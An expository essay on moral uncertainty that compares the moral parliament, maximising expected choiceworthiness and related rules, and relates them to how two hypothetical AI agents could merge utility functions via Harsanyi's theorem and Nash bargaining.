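# The moral parliament and the merging of utility functions

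## What do rival agents and rival moral theories have in common?

A moral theory is a view that ranks a person's options morally. According to utilitarianism, the best option is the one that produces the most welfare, while in a duty-based ethics some acts are wrong however much good they would do. Many people do not know which moral theory is true, which philosophers call moral uncertainty. They still have to choose one course of action, even though the theories they take seriously rank their options differently. Two agents with different goals and a shared stock of resources face a similar problem, because they also have to turn two rankings into one plan.

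Suppose a donor has £1,000 to give away and finds two moral theories plausible. On one, only human welfare matters. On the other, the welfare of every sentient animal matters. Charity A buys malaria nets. Charity B runs a veterinary service in poor villages, which raises families' incomes and protects their animals from disease. Charity C campaigns to get hens out of cages. Charity D runs a service like B's, but wastefully, and does less for both people and animals.

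Now suppose two AI systems share a data centre. The first aims to prove theorems and the second to forecast the weather. Plan A uses every machine for theorems, and plan C uses every machine for forecasts. Plan B gives each task the machines that suit it, while plan D divides the machines at random. The same table of numbers can describe both this choice and the donor's.

### Credence, choiceworthiness and a disputed "should"

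The donor's credence in a theory is the probability she gives to its being true. Suppose her credence is 0.6 in the human-only theory and 0.4 in the other. An option's choiceworthiness is how good it is according to a given theory. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) uses the term for the strength of the reasons in the option's favour. Some theories only rank options from best to worst. Others also determine how much better one option is than another, so we can write choiceworthiness as a number for those theories.

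In one sense of "should", the donor should do whatever is best on the true moral theory, whether or not she knows which theory that is. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, compare her with a walker who packs waterproofs on a day that turns out dry. The walker carried the weight for nothing, but packing them may still have been sensible given the chance of rain. They assume that "should" has a similar second sense under moral uncertainty, in which what the donor should do depends on her credences in the theories.

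A medical case from MacAskill and colleagues gives the best reason to think that "should" has more than one sense. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients: Anne, a woman, and Charlotte, a chimpanzee. The whole vial would save Anne at a welfare level of 50 or Charlotte at a level of 100. Half a vial each would save both at 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as human welfare. Splitting the drug is slightly wrong on both theories, so in the first sense of "should" she certainly should not split it. But giving the whole vial to either patient has a 50% chance of being gravely wrong, and taking that risk seems reckless. If "should" had only one sense, the thought that Susan should split the drug would contradict both of the theories she takes seriously.

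Some philosophers deny that the second sense matters, or that it exists. Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, argues that if people's moral credences determined what they should do, anyone certain of a false moral view should act on it and would be blameless for doing so. She thinks false moral beliefs do not excuse. In her example, Bob has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, as he taught her brother, but after hearing some conservative speeches he is 10 per cent sure that teaching a woman to drive is a grave wrong. If the wrong would be grave enough, Bob's credences count in favour of breaking his promise, and Harman thinks Sue would be right to resent him for it. Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, holds that there is no such wrong as moral recklessness, and that avoiding it would require "moral fetishism", an unpleasant concern for rightness as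 such. Hedden, in *Does MITE Make Right?*, adds that people may be able to know moral truths by reflection alone, which would make moral ignorance different from ignorance of what is in a pill bottle.

The replies are good but do not settle the matter. Sepielli (2016), in *Moral uncertainty and fetishistic motivation*, denies that acting on one's moral credences requires a concern for rightness as such, denies that such a concern is bad, and argues that a bad motive would not make the principle false. MacAskill and colleagues point out that Weatherson himself lets a person hold back because an act might be cowardly, which is already a response to moral risk. Against Harman, they hold that certainty alone excuses nobody, and that Susan has an excuse because she considered all the evidence she could get. Sepielli (2017), in *How moral uncertaintism can be both true and interesting*, would replace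 the credences a person happens to have with the probabilities that the evidence supports, so Bob's 10 per cent would matter only if the speeches were good evidence. But evidence can mislead, and then someone like Sue still suffers for another person's reasonable mistake. Hedden's point seems weaker, since a truth that reflection could reach in principle is of little use to a donor who must decide this week. If the deniers are right, calculations with moral credences do not determine what the donor should do, though the mathematics, which also applies to the two AIs, would still hold.

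### Utility functions and the Pareto frontier

Utility plays the same role for an agent as choiceworthiness does for a moral theory. A utility function is a set of numbers that represents an agent's preferences. The following numbers are invented and can be read as either utilities or degrees of choiceworthiness.

| Option | Human-only theory, or first AI | All-animals theory, or second AI |
|---|---|---|
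| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 10 |
| D | 6 | 5 |

Gambles give the numbers their meaning. The first AI's 8 for plan B records that it is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble with a 0.8 chance of A and a 0.2 chance of C, because 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The second AI is indifferent between B for certain and a 0.7 chance of C with a 0.3 chance of A. The sum in each case is the gamble's expected utility, the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

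EU(X) = Σ pᵢ × u(oᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of outcome oᵢ if the agent chooses X, and u is the utility function. An agent that ranks all gambles this way, using one utility function, is an expected-utility maximiser.

The 0.8 is a fact about the first AI's preferences, but the 10 and the 0 are conventions. Writing 110 for A, 90 for B, 70 for D and 10 for C would leave the ranking of every gamble the same. Hedden explains that if a function V represents a set of preferences, so does aV + b for any positive a and any b. The zero and the unit are therefore arbitrary, as on the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. The 0 under A in the right-hand column means only that the second AI ranks plan A last of the four, not that the plan is worthless to it. Similarly, nothing makes the 10 at the top of the first column equal to the 10 in the second.

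The same is true of moral theories that settle how much better one option is than another, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt model each theory with a function of this kind. Some theories do not fit the model, and the likeness to expected-utility maximisers does not extend to them. Hedden's example is an absolute ban on murder, under which any chance of murdering someone, however small, is worse than doing nothing, even if the other possible outcome is a rescue. No gamble between murder and rescue is then exactly as good as doing nothing, so ordinary numbers cannot represent the theory.

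The donor and the AIs can rule out some options without a common scale, before anyone has settled how much the numbers in one column count against those in the other. Option D scores lower than B in both columns, so they can discard it. The options from which no party can gain without another losing form the Pareto frontier, and in the table these are A, B and C. Rescaling a column never changes which options are on the frontier. Gambles can be on it as well. A coin toss between A and B has expected scores of 9 and 3.5, and no available option beats it in one column without scoring lower in the other. A coin toss between A and C has expected scores of 5 and 5, which is worse than B for both sides, so it can also be discarded. The donor and the AIs need a further rule to choose among the remaining options.

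### Two rules for the donor

The simplest rule, which philosophers call "my favourite theory", is to act only on the moral theory in which one has the most credence. The donor's favourite is the human-only theory, so she buys malaria nets and ignores the right-hand column. The rule is easy to apply and never requires an intertheoretic comparison, which compares how much things matter on one moral theory with how much they matter on another.

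The first difficulty for the rule of following one's favourite theory is how to count theories. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine someone who is 90 per cent sure of utilitarianism and 10 per cent sure of egoism, on which each person should serve only her own interests. If her credence in utilitarianism is split equally among ten slightly different versions, each gets 9 per cent and egoism becomes her favourite theory. The rule can then require an act that she is 90 per cent sure is wrong. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, answers with a test he had proposed earlier with Olle Torpman, which treats two versions as one theory if the person is certain never to face a choice on which they disagree. MacAskill and colleagues reply that versions which disagree only in rare cases still count as separate theories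 under this test. In their example, a person is 98 per cent sure of prioritarianism, on which benefits to the worse-off count for more, but divides that credence equally among 98 versions. She would have to follow utilitarianism, in which she has only 2 per cent credence. Gustafsson responds that if the 98 versions belong together, whatever makes them belong together is a better test and the rule could adopt it, but he does not say what that test is.

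The rule also ignores how much is at stake under each theory. Suppose, with numbers adapted from Gustafsson, that a person has a credence of 0.6 in one theory and 0.4 in another. She can go up, which scores 5 on the first theory and 1 on the second, or down, which scores 4 on both. Under "my favourite theory" she goes up, which gains one unit on the first theory and loses three on the second. A defender can object that the units belong to different theories, so nobody has shown that the second theory has more at stake. Gustafsson grants this but still rejects the rule, which he once defended.

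His new argument starts with a person who divides her credence evenly between two theories. She knows that she is about to read an argument that will move her to 0.6 and 0.4, in favour of one theory or the other. She will then choose between an option worth 5 on the theory she favours and 1 on its rival, and an option worth 4 on both. Under the rule, she always takes the first option. If the first theory is true, there is a 0.6 chance that the argument she reads will favour it, so her policy has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, whereas always taking the second option gives 4. The same is true if the second theory is correct. Her policy is therefore worse on every theory she takes seriously. This objection is harder to escape than the complaint about stakes, and no step in it compares the units of one theory with those of the other.

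The main rival to the moral parliament is maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC), which handles moral uncertainty the way expected utility theory handles uncertainty about the weather. For each option, an agent multiplies its choiceworthiness under each theory by their credence in that theory and adds the products. The agent then chooses the option with the highest total.

EC(X) = Σ cᵢ × CWᵢ(X)

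In this formula, cᵢ is the credence in theory i, and CWᵢ(X) is the choiceworthiness of X according to that theory. If the donor takes the table at face value, A scores 6, B scores 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 7 = 7.6, C scores 4 and D scores 5.6, so she pays for the veterinary service. MEC also gives the intuitive answer for Susan. If human welfare matters equally in both of her theories, splitting the drug scores 73.5 and each alternative scores 50.

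MEC can give extreme theories too much influence, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. Newberry and Ord describe a theory on which killing any animal, even the smallest insect, is as bad as killing a human being. Someone with a credence of one in a thousand in this theory would have to follow it whenever its stakes were more than 999 times those of her other theories, and walking across a lawn might raise them that high. MEC partly inherits this problem from ordinary expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* mentions a similar worry that expected utility may give too much importance to tiny probabilities of astronomically good or bad outcomes.

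A more basic objection is that MEC requires intertheoretic comparisons. Multiplying the right-hand column of the table by ten changes nothing in the all-animals theory, but option C then scores 40 and B 32.8, so the donor's money goes to the hens. Hedden shows that a seemingly harmless choice of units can have very bad results. In one example, a policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. A person is unsure whether total or average happiness is what matters, and she measures both in the same units. Under MEC, she should adopt the policy unless she is more than 99.99999999 per cent confident that the average is what matters. Philosophers have proposed several ways to set the exchange rate between theories, but each is open to dispute.

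The two AIs would face the same problem if they tried to add up their columns. They also have no credences to multiply by, because neither doubts its goal. They might still attempt a merger, in which two or more agents replace themselves with one successor that pursues an agreed combination of their goals. To build it, they would have to agree on a weight for each agent, which is the number that multiplies its utility function before the functions are added.

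The donor could imagine a moral parliament, an assembly in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it, and let the delegates negotiate. A person uncertain between moral theories and two agents about to merge can therefore look like the same problem. Whether they are the same, and whether a merged AI is best understood as one agent with a fixed moral parliament, depends on what the weights stand for and how the parties arrive at them.

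## How does a moral parliament reach a decision?

Nick Bostrom proposed the moral parliament in a 2009 blog post, *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, about work he was doing with Toby Ord. They wanted an alternative to expected utility because, on many moral theories, people should not always maximise it. The person gives each moral theory seats in proportion to their credence in it, so the donor's parliament of 100 would have 60 delegates for the human-only theory and 40 for the all-animals theory. The delegates bargain for one another's support on various issues and then vote, and the person does whatever the parliament decides.

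With an ordinary majority vote, the 60 delegates could outvote the other 40 every time, so they would have no reason to bargain and the donor would be back to following her favourite theory. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that the parliament chooses by lottery, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins. Because the delegates believe in the lottery, they don't treat 50 per cent of the votes as a threshold for absolute power. Because there is no actual lottery, the donor doesn't have to act at random.

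If each of the donor's delegates votes for her own favourite, they expect a 0.6 chance of malaria nets (A) and a 0.4 chance of the hen campaign (C). With the scores from the earlier table, that lottery is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on the human-only theory and 0.4 × 10 = 4 on the all-animals theory. The veterinary service (B) is worth 8 on the human-only theory and 7 on the all-animals theory. Both groups gain by agreeing to vote for B, which then wins with all 100 votes.

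The agreement has to bind both groups, though. If the 40 keep their promise to vote for B, the 60 could go back to A and expect 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2 instead of 8. Similarly, if the 60 vote for B, the 40 could vote for C and expect 8.2 instead of 7. If both groups break the promise, they are back at 6 and 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Bostrom's post has no rule for enforcing deals. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a 2014 discussion on the forum LessWrong that tried to make the model precise, lists prisoners' dilemmas among the details still to work out.

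Bostrom gives the example of a person with 10 per cent credence in total utilitarianism, the view that the best act is the one that produces the most happiness overall, and 90 per cent in egoism. The parliament would mostly serve the person's own satisfaction. But the utilitarian delegates could give up influence on most issues to get their way on the few they think most important. The person might then give part of their income to research on existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future, and otherwise live selfishly.

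He calls the model "a kind of metaphor" that gets things roughly right and leaves a good deal undetermined. In a later comment he added that the delegates should not blackmail each other, but he had no full account of what the ban would cover, and no rule for setting the agenda. A delegate who can threaten to vote for something monstrous may win concessions far out of proportion to the credence in her theory. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the design of the negotiations was the part of the proposal most open to question. He asked whether any form of negotiation matches the right answer, or whether the parliament is only an awkward tool for getting closer to it.

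### Newberry and Ord's version

Newberry and Ord favour proportional-chances voting, in which each delegate has one vote on each motion and an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Before voting, the delegates can trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise. Newberry and Ord keep Bostrom's trick of letting the delegates believe that this rule decides the outcome, when in fact the option with the most votes wins. They think even a strong majority would then make real concessions, because the delegates would believe that any option with some votes could win.

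An example in Greaves's *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty* shows how vote trading could work. A person divides her credence evenly between a utilitarian theory and a common-sense one. She must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to reducing existential risk or to the local needy. On the utilitarian theory, killing the one is better by 1 unit and the existential-risk donation is better by 19. On the common-sense theory, letting the two die is better by 19 and the local donation is better by 1. The utilitarian delegates can agree to let the two die in exchange for the existential-risk donation. Both theories then score 9 out of a possible 10, whereas a coin toss on each issue would give both an average of zero. Greaves gets this result from the Nash solution, a formal bargaining rule, but a plain exchange of votes would produce it too.

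Newberry and Ord argue that their parliament avoids the main problems of its rivals. Someone with a credence of one in a thousand in the theory about insects would give it one delegate in a thousand, however high the theory's stakes. The parliament also seems to avoid the problem of counting theories. If utilitarianism has 90 delegates and egoism has 10, the result is the same whether the 90 represent one version of utilitarianism or ten, provided the versions agree about the choice at hand.

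But the versions may not agree. Suppose each of the ten has a slightly different favourite, and all ten rank the egoists' option as terrible. Each utilitarian option gets 9 votes, and the egoists' option wins with 10. The utilitarian delegates see no point in combining their votes because they believe a lottery will decide the outcome, and moving votes among their own ten options would leave the egoists' chance at 10 per cent. Harras, a commenter on Bostrom's post, raised this objection years earlier. Newberry and Ord adopted the simple count to stop an option with very little support from winning, but here it guarantees that an option 90 delegates oppose will win. In the 2014 discussion, people suggested approval voting, in which delegates can vote for several options, or eliminating options round by round. Either would fix this case, but Newberry and Ord's argument that majorities have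 a reason to compromise relies on proportional chances, so someone would have to make it again for the new rule.

How strongly delegates feel about a decision affects the outcome only when they have something to trade. Suppose there is only one yes-or-no decision, and 51 delegates slightly prefer yes while 49 think yes would be a catastrophe. The 49 have no other votes to offer, so yes wins. One reply in the 2014 discussion was that the delegates should bargain before they know which decisions will arise.

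### Kira's Dinner

Newberry and Ord compare the rules using a case they call Kira's Dinner. Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. Under Human Welfare, only human welfare matters. Under Vertebrate Welfare, the welfare of animals such as pigs also matters, but that of clams is negligible. Under Animal Welfare, clams matter too. No Pork is a duty-based view that forbids eating pork.

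| Moral view | Kira's credence | Dinners she may order on this view |
|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare | 40% | Only the pie |
| Vertebrate Welfare | 30% | Only the linguine |
| Animal Welfare | 10% | Only the curry |
| No Pork | 20% | The linguine or the curry |

Under "my favourite theory", Kira orders the pork pie. A related rule, "my favourite option", is to choose the option most likely to be permissible. For Kira that is the linguine, which has a 50 per cent chance of being permissible, against 40 for the pie and 30 for the curry. This rule does not depend on how she counts theories, but it ignores stakes.

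Newberry and Ord think Kira would plausibly order the curry under MEC, though the case doesn't include enough numbers to prove it. No Pork is neutral between the curry and the linguine. If the three welfare views give Kira's pleasure the same value, the extra pleasure of the linguine counts in its favour on views with a combined credence of 0.7. The harm to the clams counts against it only on Animal Welfare, which has a credence of 0.1. The curry therefore wins if its advantage over the linguine on Animal Welfare is more than seven times that extra pleasure. This seems likely if killing clams for food is a serious wrong on that view.

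They expect the parliament to choose the curry as well, because most delegates would oppose the pie, the Animal Welfare delegates would try to talk the others out of the linguine, and nobody would strongly object to the curry. But this seems doubtful under their own rules. The curry is the worst of the three dinners for the 40 Human Welfare delegates, so they would never give up a lottery over the three for a guaranteed curry. The 30 Vertebrate Welfare delegates also prefer the linguine to the curry. The ten Animal Welfare delegates could trade votes on other issues for the others' support, but they have nothing to offer if the parliament is only deciding dinner. A deal on the linguine looks more likely, provided the Human Welfare delegates think it nearly as good as the pie.

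Without a deal, the result depends on the 20 No Pork delegates, who have no preference between the linguine and the curry. They believe that neither vote would change the pie's chances. If 11 of them vote for the curry, the linguine gets 39 votes and the pie wins with 40, even though 60 delegates think it is impermissible. Harras's objection therefore applies to the example that Newberry and Ord chose to illustrate their proposal.

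### Does MEC miss good compromises?

Newberry and Ord's other argument for the parliament is that MEC rarely selects a compromise. Imagine a graph on which each option is a point, with its score on one theory along one axis and its score on another theory along the other. Under MEC, two options are equally good if they have the same weighted sum:

w₁x + w₂y = constant

Here x and y are the two scores, and the weights w₁ and w₂ combine the person's credences with the exchange rate between the theories. The equation describes a straight line, and the weights set its slope. The best option under MEC is the first point the line touches as it slides in from the top right of the graph.

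If one option is at (10, 0) and another is at (0, 10), each is excellent on one theory and barely acceptable on the other. A compromise at (4, 4) lies below the line that joins them, so MEC doesn't select it under any weights. A compromise at (6, 6) lies above the line, but if the weights add up to 1, MEC selects it only when both weights are between 0.4 and 0.6. Newberry and Ord think a good rule would choose compromises more readily.

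The complaint is weak for points below the line, such as (4, 4). A coin toss between the two extremes has an expected score of 5 on each theory, which is better than 4. Delegates who expect a lottery would not accept (4, 4) either. Whatever the credences, the two sides' expected scores without a deal add up to 10, while the scores at (4, 4) add up to 8, so at least one side would lose by accepting it.

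Above the line, the parliament and MEC can reach different decisions. Suppose the credences are 0.7 and 0.3, and take the scores at face value. Under MEC, the first theory's favourite scores 7, the compromise at (6, 6) scores 6 and the second theory's favourite scores 3. In the parliament, the two groups of delegates expect 7 and 3 if they make no deal. If they agree to cast 65 votes for the compromise and 35 for the first theory's favourite, they expect 7.4 and 3.9, so both groups prefer the deal. The compromise then wins the actual count, but it gives the first theory only 6, less than its delegates expected without a deal. Had they known the real rule, they would have used their majority to get their favourite, which gives them 10. The compromise therefore depends on deceiving them, so it is hard to count it in the parliament's favour.

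Greaves notes that MEC can also favour a middle course when returns diminish. If half the donor's money would do 70 per cent as much good for either cause as all of it would, an even split between A and C lies at (7, 7), and MEC prefers it to either extreme when the weights are equal. She adds that hedging is just as appealing when people are unsure of ordinary facts, where a parliament of moral theories has no role, which suggests that the appeal of compromise has little to do with moral disagreement.

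### Can every rule be a parliament?

Newberry and Ord suggest that the rival rules are parliaments with different procedures. "My favourite theory" gives the largest party absolute power. "My favourite option" is approval voting, and MEC is range voting, in which each delegate scores every option and the highest total wins. Neither of these two allows deals or tactical votes. Different exchange rates between theories correspond to different limits on the scores, such as a rule that every delegate must give 0 to her worst option and 1 to her best.

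They admit that this may mean the moral parliament adds little of substance. That seems right for the bare framework. Kira's parliament could order any of the three dinners, depending on its procedure, so telling her to follow it does not tell her what to eat. The worry applies less to proportional-chances voting with negotiation, which can lead to a different choice from MEC, as in the case of the 70 and 30 delegates. But Newberry and Ord have to forbid negotiation to turn MEC or "my favourite option" into a parliament, and they specify it less than any other part of their own proposal.

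Newberry and Ord hope that political theory will help people choose a procedure, and they note that a dictatorship of the largest party does not look desirable. But such a dictatorship is wrong partly because it is unfair to the people it ignores, and ignoring a moral theory does not wrong anyone. Political theorists also have not agreed on which kind of parliament is best. Newberry and Ord concede that fully specifying a moral parliament may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government, and that votes on separate choices can form a cycle.

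### Parliaments for philanthropic budgets

These ideas suit charitable budgets because a donor can divide money among several theories. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant start from the intuition that someone with x per cent credence in a theory should spend x per cent of her resources as it recommends. They say that Open Philanthropy, which made grants on behalf of the billionaires Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, appeared to follow something like this rule.

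The rule can waste money when theories conflict. In one of their examples, Jane splits her credence equally between total utilitarianism, on which she should fund a fertility programme, and anti-natalism, on which she should fund contraception. If she gives half her money to each cause, the effects cancel out, even though malaria nets have some value on both theories. Representatives of the two theories would face the same kind of prisoner's dilemma as the donor's delegates. Kaczmarek and colleagues propose that the representatives bargain. Plant's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022) explored an earlier version, in which each theory's agent receives a share of the person's resources proportional to her credence in that theory.

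Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has built an online Moral Parliament Tool for donors. The user fills a parliament with delegates for various worldviews and selects from 19 hypothetical charitable projects. The software scores each project under each worldview, based on the worldview's values, the project's beneficiaries and the size of its effects. The user then chooses a method for dividing the budget.

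Rethink Priorities' companion document *Metanormative Methods*, by Hayley Clatterbuck, Derek Shiller and Arvo Muñoz Morán, separates voting from bargaining, which Bostrom combined. In the voting methods, a single body decides how to spend the whole budget. In the bargaining method, each worldview controls its own share and spends it as it likes unless everyone gains from a deal. Deals are fairly rare in the tool. Two worldviews with different first choices can settle on a shared second choice, but only if it is more than half as good as the first.

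Rethink Priorities also used the tool to model the effective altruism community, whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and time. Based on a 2019 survey, it gave two thirds of the seats to utilitarian worldviews. It then compared methods using the same delegates and projects. "My favourite theory" favoured projects against global catastrophes, MEC divided the money between shrimp welfare and AI risk, and a ranked vote favoured shrimp welfare. Approval voting and bargaining spread the money widely. Rethink Priorities' *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization* argues that the choice of method may matter more than the choice of moral theory, particularly for people whose credence is spread thinly over many theories.

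The tool's results also depend on guesses about the projects. When Rethink Priorities multiplied the assumed scale of one existential-risk project by ten, it went from performing poorly to being a favourite under MEC and bargaining, though not under approval voting. The organisation also warns that duty-based theories may not fit its scoring system.

The delegates in the tool follow formulas and never debate or draft a motion. Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler want to restore that part of Newberry and Ord's proposal by using AI models as delegates for duty-based ethics, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. The models would discuss a question and then vote on it.

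## How are two agents' utility functions merged into one?

The computer engineer Wei Dai began *trade or merge?* (2008), a mailing-list message, with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these costs but adds agency costs, the expense of getting managers and staff to serve the owners' interests instead of their own.

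Dai thought two AIs would face the same choice and find merging much more attractive. They could build a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, then give it all their information and assets. A company has to supervise its managers for as long as it exists, whereas the two AIs would only have to check, while building the successor, that it would pursue the agreed goal. Dai expected this to be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. If he is right, a whole society of AIs might merge voluntarily into one. Minds that cannot merge could each rewrite themselves to maximise the same combined function, as long as someone they trusted could verify the change. That process might stop with two groups left, because no third party would remain to verify the change.

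This argument about costs doesn't explain why the successor's goal should be a weighted average of the parents' utilities rather than, say, their product. An older theorem from welfare economics provides a reason to use the weighted average.

### Why a weighted sum?

The economist John Harsanyi published the theorem in 1955 as part of an argument for utilitarianism. Applied to a merger, it has four assumptions:

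- Each parent is an expected-utility maximiser.
- The successor is one too.
- All three give the same probabilities to the same outcomes.
- The successor respects unanimity. If both parents are indifferent between two gambles, so is the successor, and if one parent prefers a gamble and the other has no objection, the successor prefers it as well.

It follows that the successor's utility function is a weighted sum of its parents' functions, with positive weights:

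U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x)

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give an elementary proof about two people sharing fruit, and a shortened version works for the data centre. The first AI scores plans A, B and C at 10, 8 and 0, and the second scores them at 0, 7 and 10. Suppose that leaving the machines idle scores 0 for both, and give it a 0 on the successor's scale as well. Now compare two gambles. One is a 50 per cent chance of plan B and a 50 per cent chance of idle machines. The other is a 40 per cent chance of plan A, a 35 per cent chance of plan C and a 25 per cent chance of idle machines. The first AI expects 4 from either gamble, since 0.5 × 8 = 0.4 × 10. The second expects 3.5 from either, since 0.5 × 7 = 0.35 × 10. Both parents are indifferent, so the successor must be indifferent too:

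0.5 × U(B) = 0.4 × U(A) + 0.35 × U(C)

Doubling both sides gives U(B) = 0.8 × U(A) + 0.7 × U(C). With w₁ = U(A)/10 and w₂ = U(C)/10, this becomes U(B) = 8w₁ + 7w₂, which is the weighted sum. The same method works for any other plan. Plan A is better than idle machines for the first AI and no worse for the second, so the successor has to prefer it, which makes w₁ positive. Plan C is better than idle machines for the second AI and no worse for the first, so w₂ is positive too.

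A successor that maximised the expected product of the two utilities would fail this test. It would score plan B at 56 and every other outcome in the two gambles at 0, so it would strongly prefer the first gamble even though both parents are indifferent between the two.

The argument relies heavily on the assumption that the successor is an expected-utility maximiser. Its preferences must be complete and transitive, and they must satisfy independence, which means that a preference between two gambles doesn't change when both are mixed in the same way with a third. They must also be continuous, which rules out an outcome so bad that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking. A parent that cares about having a fair chance of getting its way might object to such a successor.

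The theorem doesn't determine the weights. In the data centre, the successor chooses plan B if w₁ is between 0.375 and 3.5 times w₂. Above that range it chooses plan A, and below it plan C. So the parents could disagree sharply about the weights and still want the same plan.

Critch (2017) proves a result in the other direction in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, which considers two parties, such as two countries or a couple buying a household robot, who build one machine to act for both. If the machine can choose between policies at random, every policy on the Pareto frontier maximises some weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities. Random choice fills in the gaps between policies, so the set of possible results has no dents. For each point on the set's outer edge, there is therefore a straight line that touches the set there without cutting through it, and the slope of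 that line gives the weights. Two parents who only want to avoid waste will therefore choose a policy that maximises some weighted sum of their expected utilities, even if they never discuss weights.

The assumption of shared beliefs is easy to overlook. Dai added in a closing note that the successor should average its parents' probabilities as well as their utilities, but this can leave both parents worse off than they need to be. Suppose the first AI is 90 per cent sure that next summer will be wet and the second is 90 per cent sure that it will be dry, though the weather has no effect on how either AI scores the plans. They could agree to use plan A if the summer is wet and plan C if it is dry. Each parent then expects 0.9 × 10 = 9, more than the 8 and 7 they would get from plan B. A successor with fixed weights and one set of probabilities would never adopt this policy, because the weather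 doesn't change any plan's weighted sum and no weights give A and C equal sums above B's.

Critch shows that a machine can avoid this kind of waste only if it judges each party's interests by that party's own beliefs. In effect, the weights shift towards whichever party predicted events better. If the two AIs start with equal weights and the summer is wet, the machine multiplies the first AI's weight by 0.9 and the second's by 0.1. The ratio becomes 9 to 1, so the machine chooses plan A. After a dry summer, the ratio becomes 1 to 9 and the machine chooses plan C. Harsanyi's fixed weights are the special case in which the parties agree about the probabilities.

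MEC has the same form as Harsanyi's sum, with each theory's weight equal to the donor's credence in it times an exchange rate. The AIs have no such credences, so they have to set their weights by bargaining.

### Where the weights come from

The best-known theory of bargaining is due to the mathematician John Nash. It starts from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no deal. The Nash bargaining solution is the option x that maximises the product of the parties' gains over that point, each raised to the power of that party's bargaining power:

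(u₁(x) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(x) − d₂)^p₂

Here dᵢ is party i's disagreement payoff and pᵢ is its bargaining power. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) sets out Nash's proof that, when the parties have equal power, this is the only rule that meets four conditions. The outcome must lie on the Pareto frontier, and parties in symmetrical positions must get the same payoff. Changing the zero or unit of anyone's utility function must not change the outcome. If some options become unavailable but the agreed one remains, the parties must still choose it. Dropping the symmetry condition allows for unequal power.

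Nash's rule picks the same option whatever zero and unit each utility function uses, so the parent AIs can bargain without first agreeing on a common scale. If we multiply one AI's utilities and its disagreement payoff by ten, every product grows tenfold and the same option still has the highest product.

The bargain also determines weights for the successor. Call the Nash outcome x*, and give each party the weight

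wᵢ = pᵢ / (uᵢ(x*) − dᵢ)

To see that x* maximises the weighted sum with these weights, suppose some other option y had a higher weighted sum. The parties could then agree on a gamble that gives y with a tiny probability ε and x* otherwise, which would change party i's gain by ε × (uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(x*)). Maximising the product is the same as maximising its logarithm, p₁ ln(u₁ − d₁) + p₂ ln(u₂ − d₂). A small change in party i's gain changes this logarithm by about wᵢ = pᵢ/(uᵢ(x*) − dᵢ) times as much, so the gamble would raise it by about ε times the difference between the two weighted sums. But x* already has the highest possible product, so no such y exists. Matveenko, in *Bargaining Powers, a Surface of Weights*, proves the same result for any number of parties with disagreement payoffs at zero.

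Suppose the two AIs divide one unit of computing time. The first gets a share x, and their utilities are u₁ = √x and u₂ = √(1 − x), so additional computing time is worth less to an AI the more it already has. If they reach no deal, both get nothing. The first AI has three times the bargaining power of the second, so they maximise (√x)³ × √(1 − x), which is highest when x³(1 − x) is highest, at x = 3/4. The first AI's utility is then √0.75, or about 0.87, and the second's is 0.5. The weights are 3/0.87 ≈ 3.46 and 1/0.5 = 2, a ratio of about 1.73 to 1.

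A party's bargaining power corresponds to its weight multiplied by its gain. In the example, these products are 3.46 × 0.87 = 3 for the first AI and 2 × 0.5 = 1 for the second. If the weights themselves were 3 to 1, the successor would maximise 3√x + √(1 − x), which gives the first AI nine tenths of the computing time instead of the three quarters it bargained for. When the parties have equal power, the products are equal. *The Nash bargaining solution* (Rachmilevitch 2023) describes a matching result from Lloyd Shapley in 1969, which shows that if we rescale the utilities in the right way, the Nash outcome both maximises their sum and gives everyone the same gain.

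Besides power, the parties' fallbacks and the shape of their utility functions affect the weights, and the table shows how.

| Terms of the bargain | First AI's share | Weights, first to second |
|---|---|---|
| Equal power | 0.50 | 1 : 1 |
| Power of 3 to 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 : 1 |
| Equal power, but without a deal the first AI keeps a quarter of the time and the rest is lost | 0.71 | 1.57 : 1 |
| Equal power, but the first AI's utility is x instead of √x | 0.67 | 0.87 : 1 |

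In the third row, each AI has a reason to improve its fallback before the talks begin. In the last row, the first AI gets two thirds of the time because the second is more averse to risk. Kıbrıs reaches the same division when the European Union and a candidate country negotiate over a tariff. Yet the first AI's weight is the smaller of the two, so the weights alone don't show which side did better. The weights are correct only for the units each AI uses to state its utilities.

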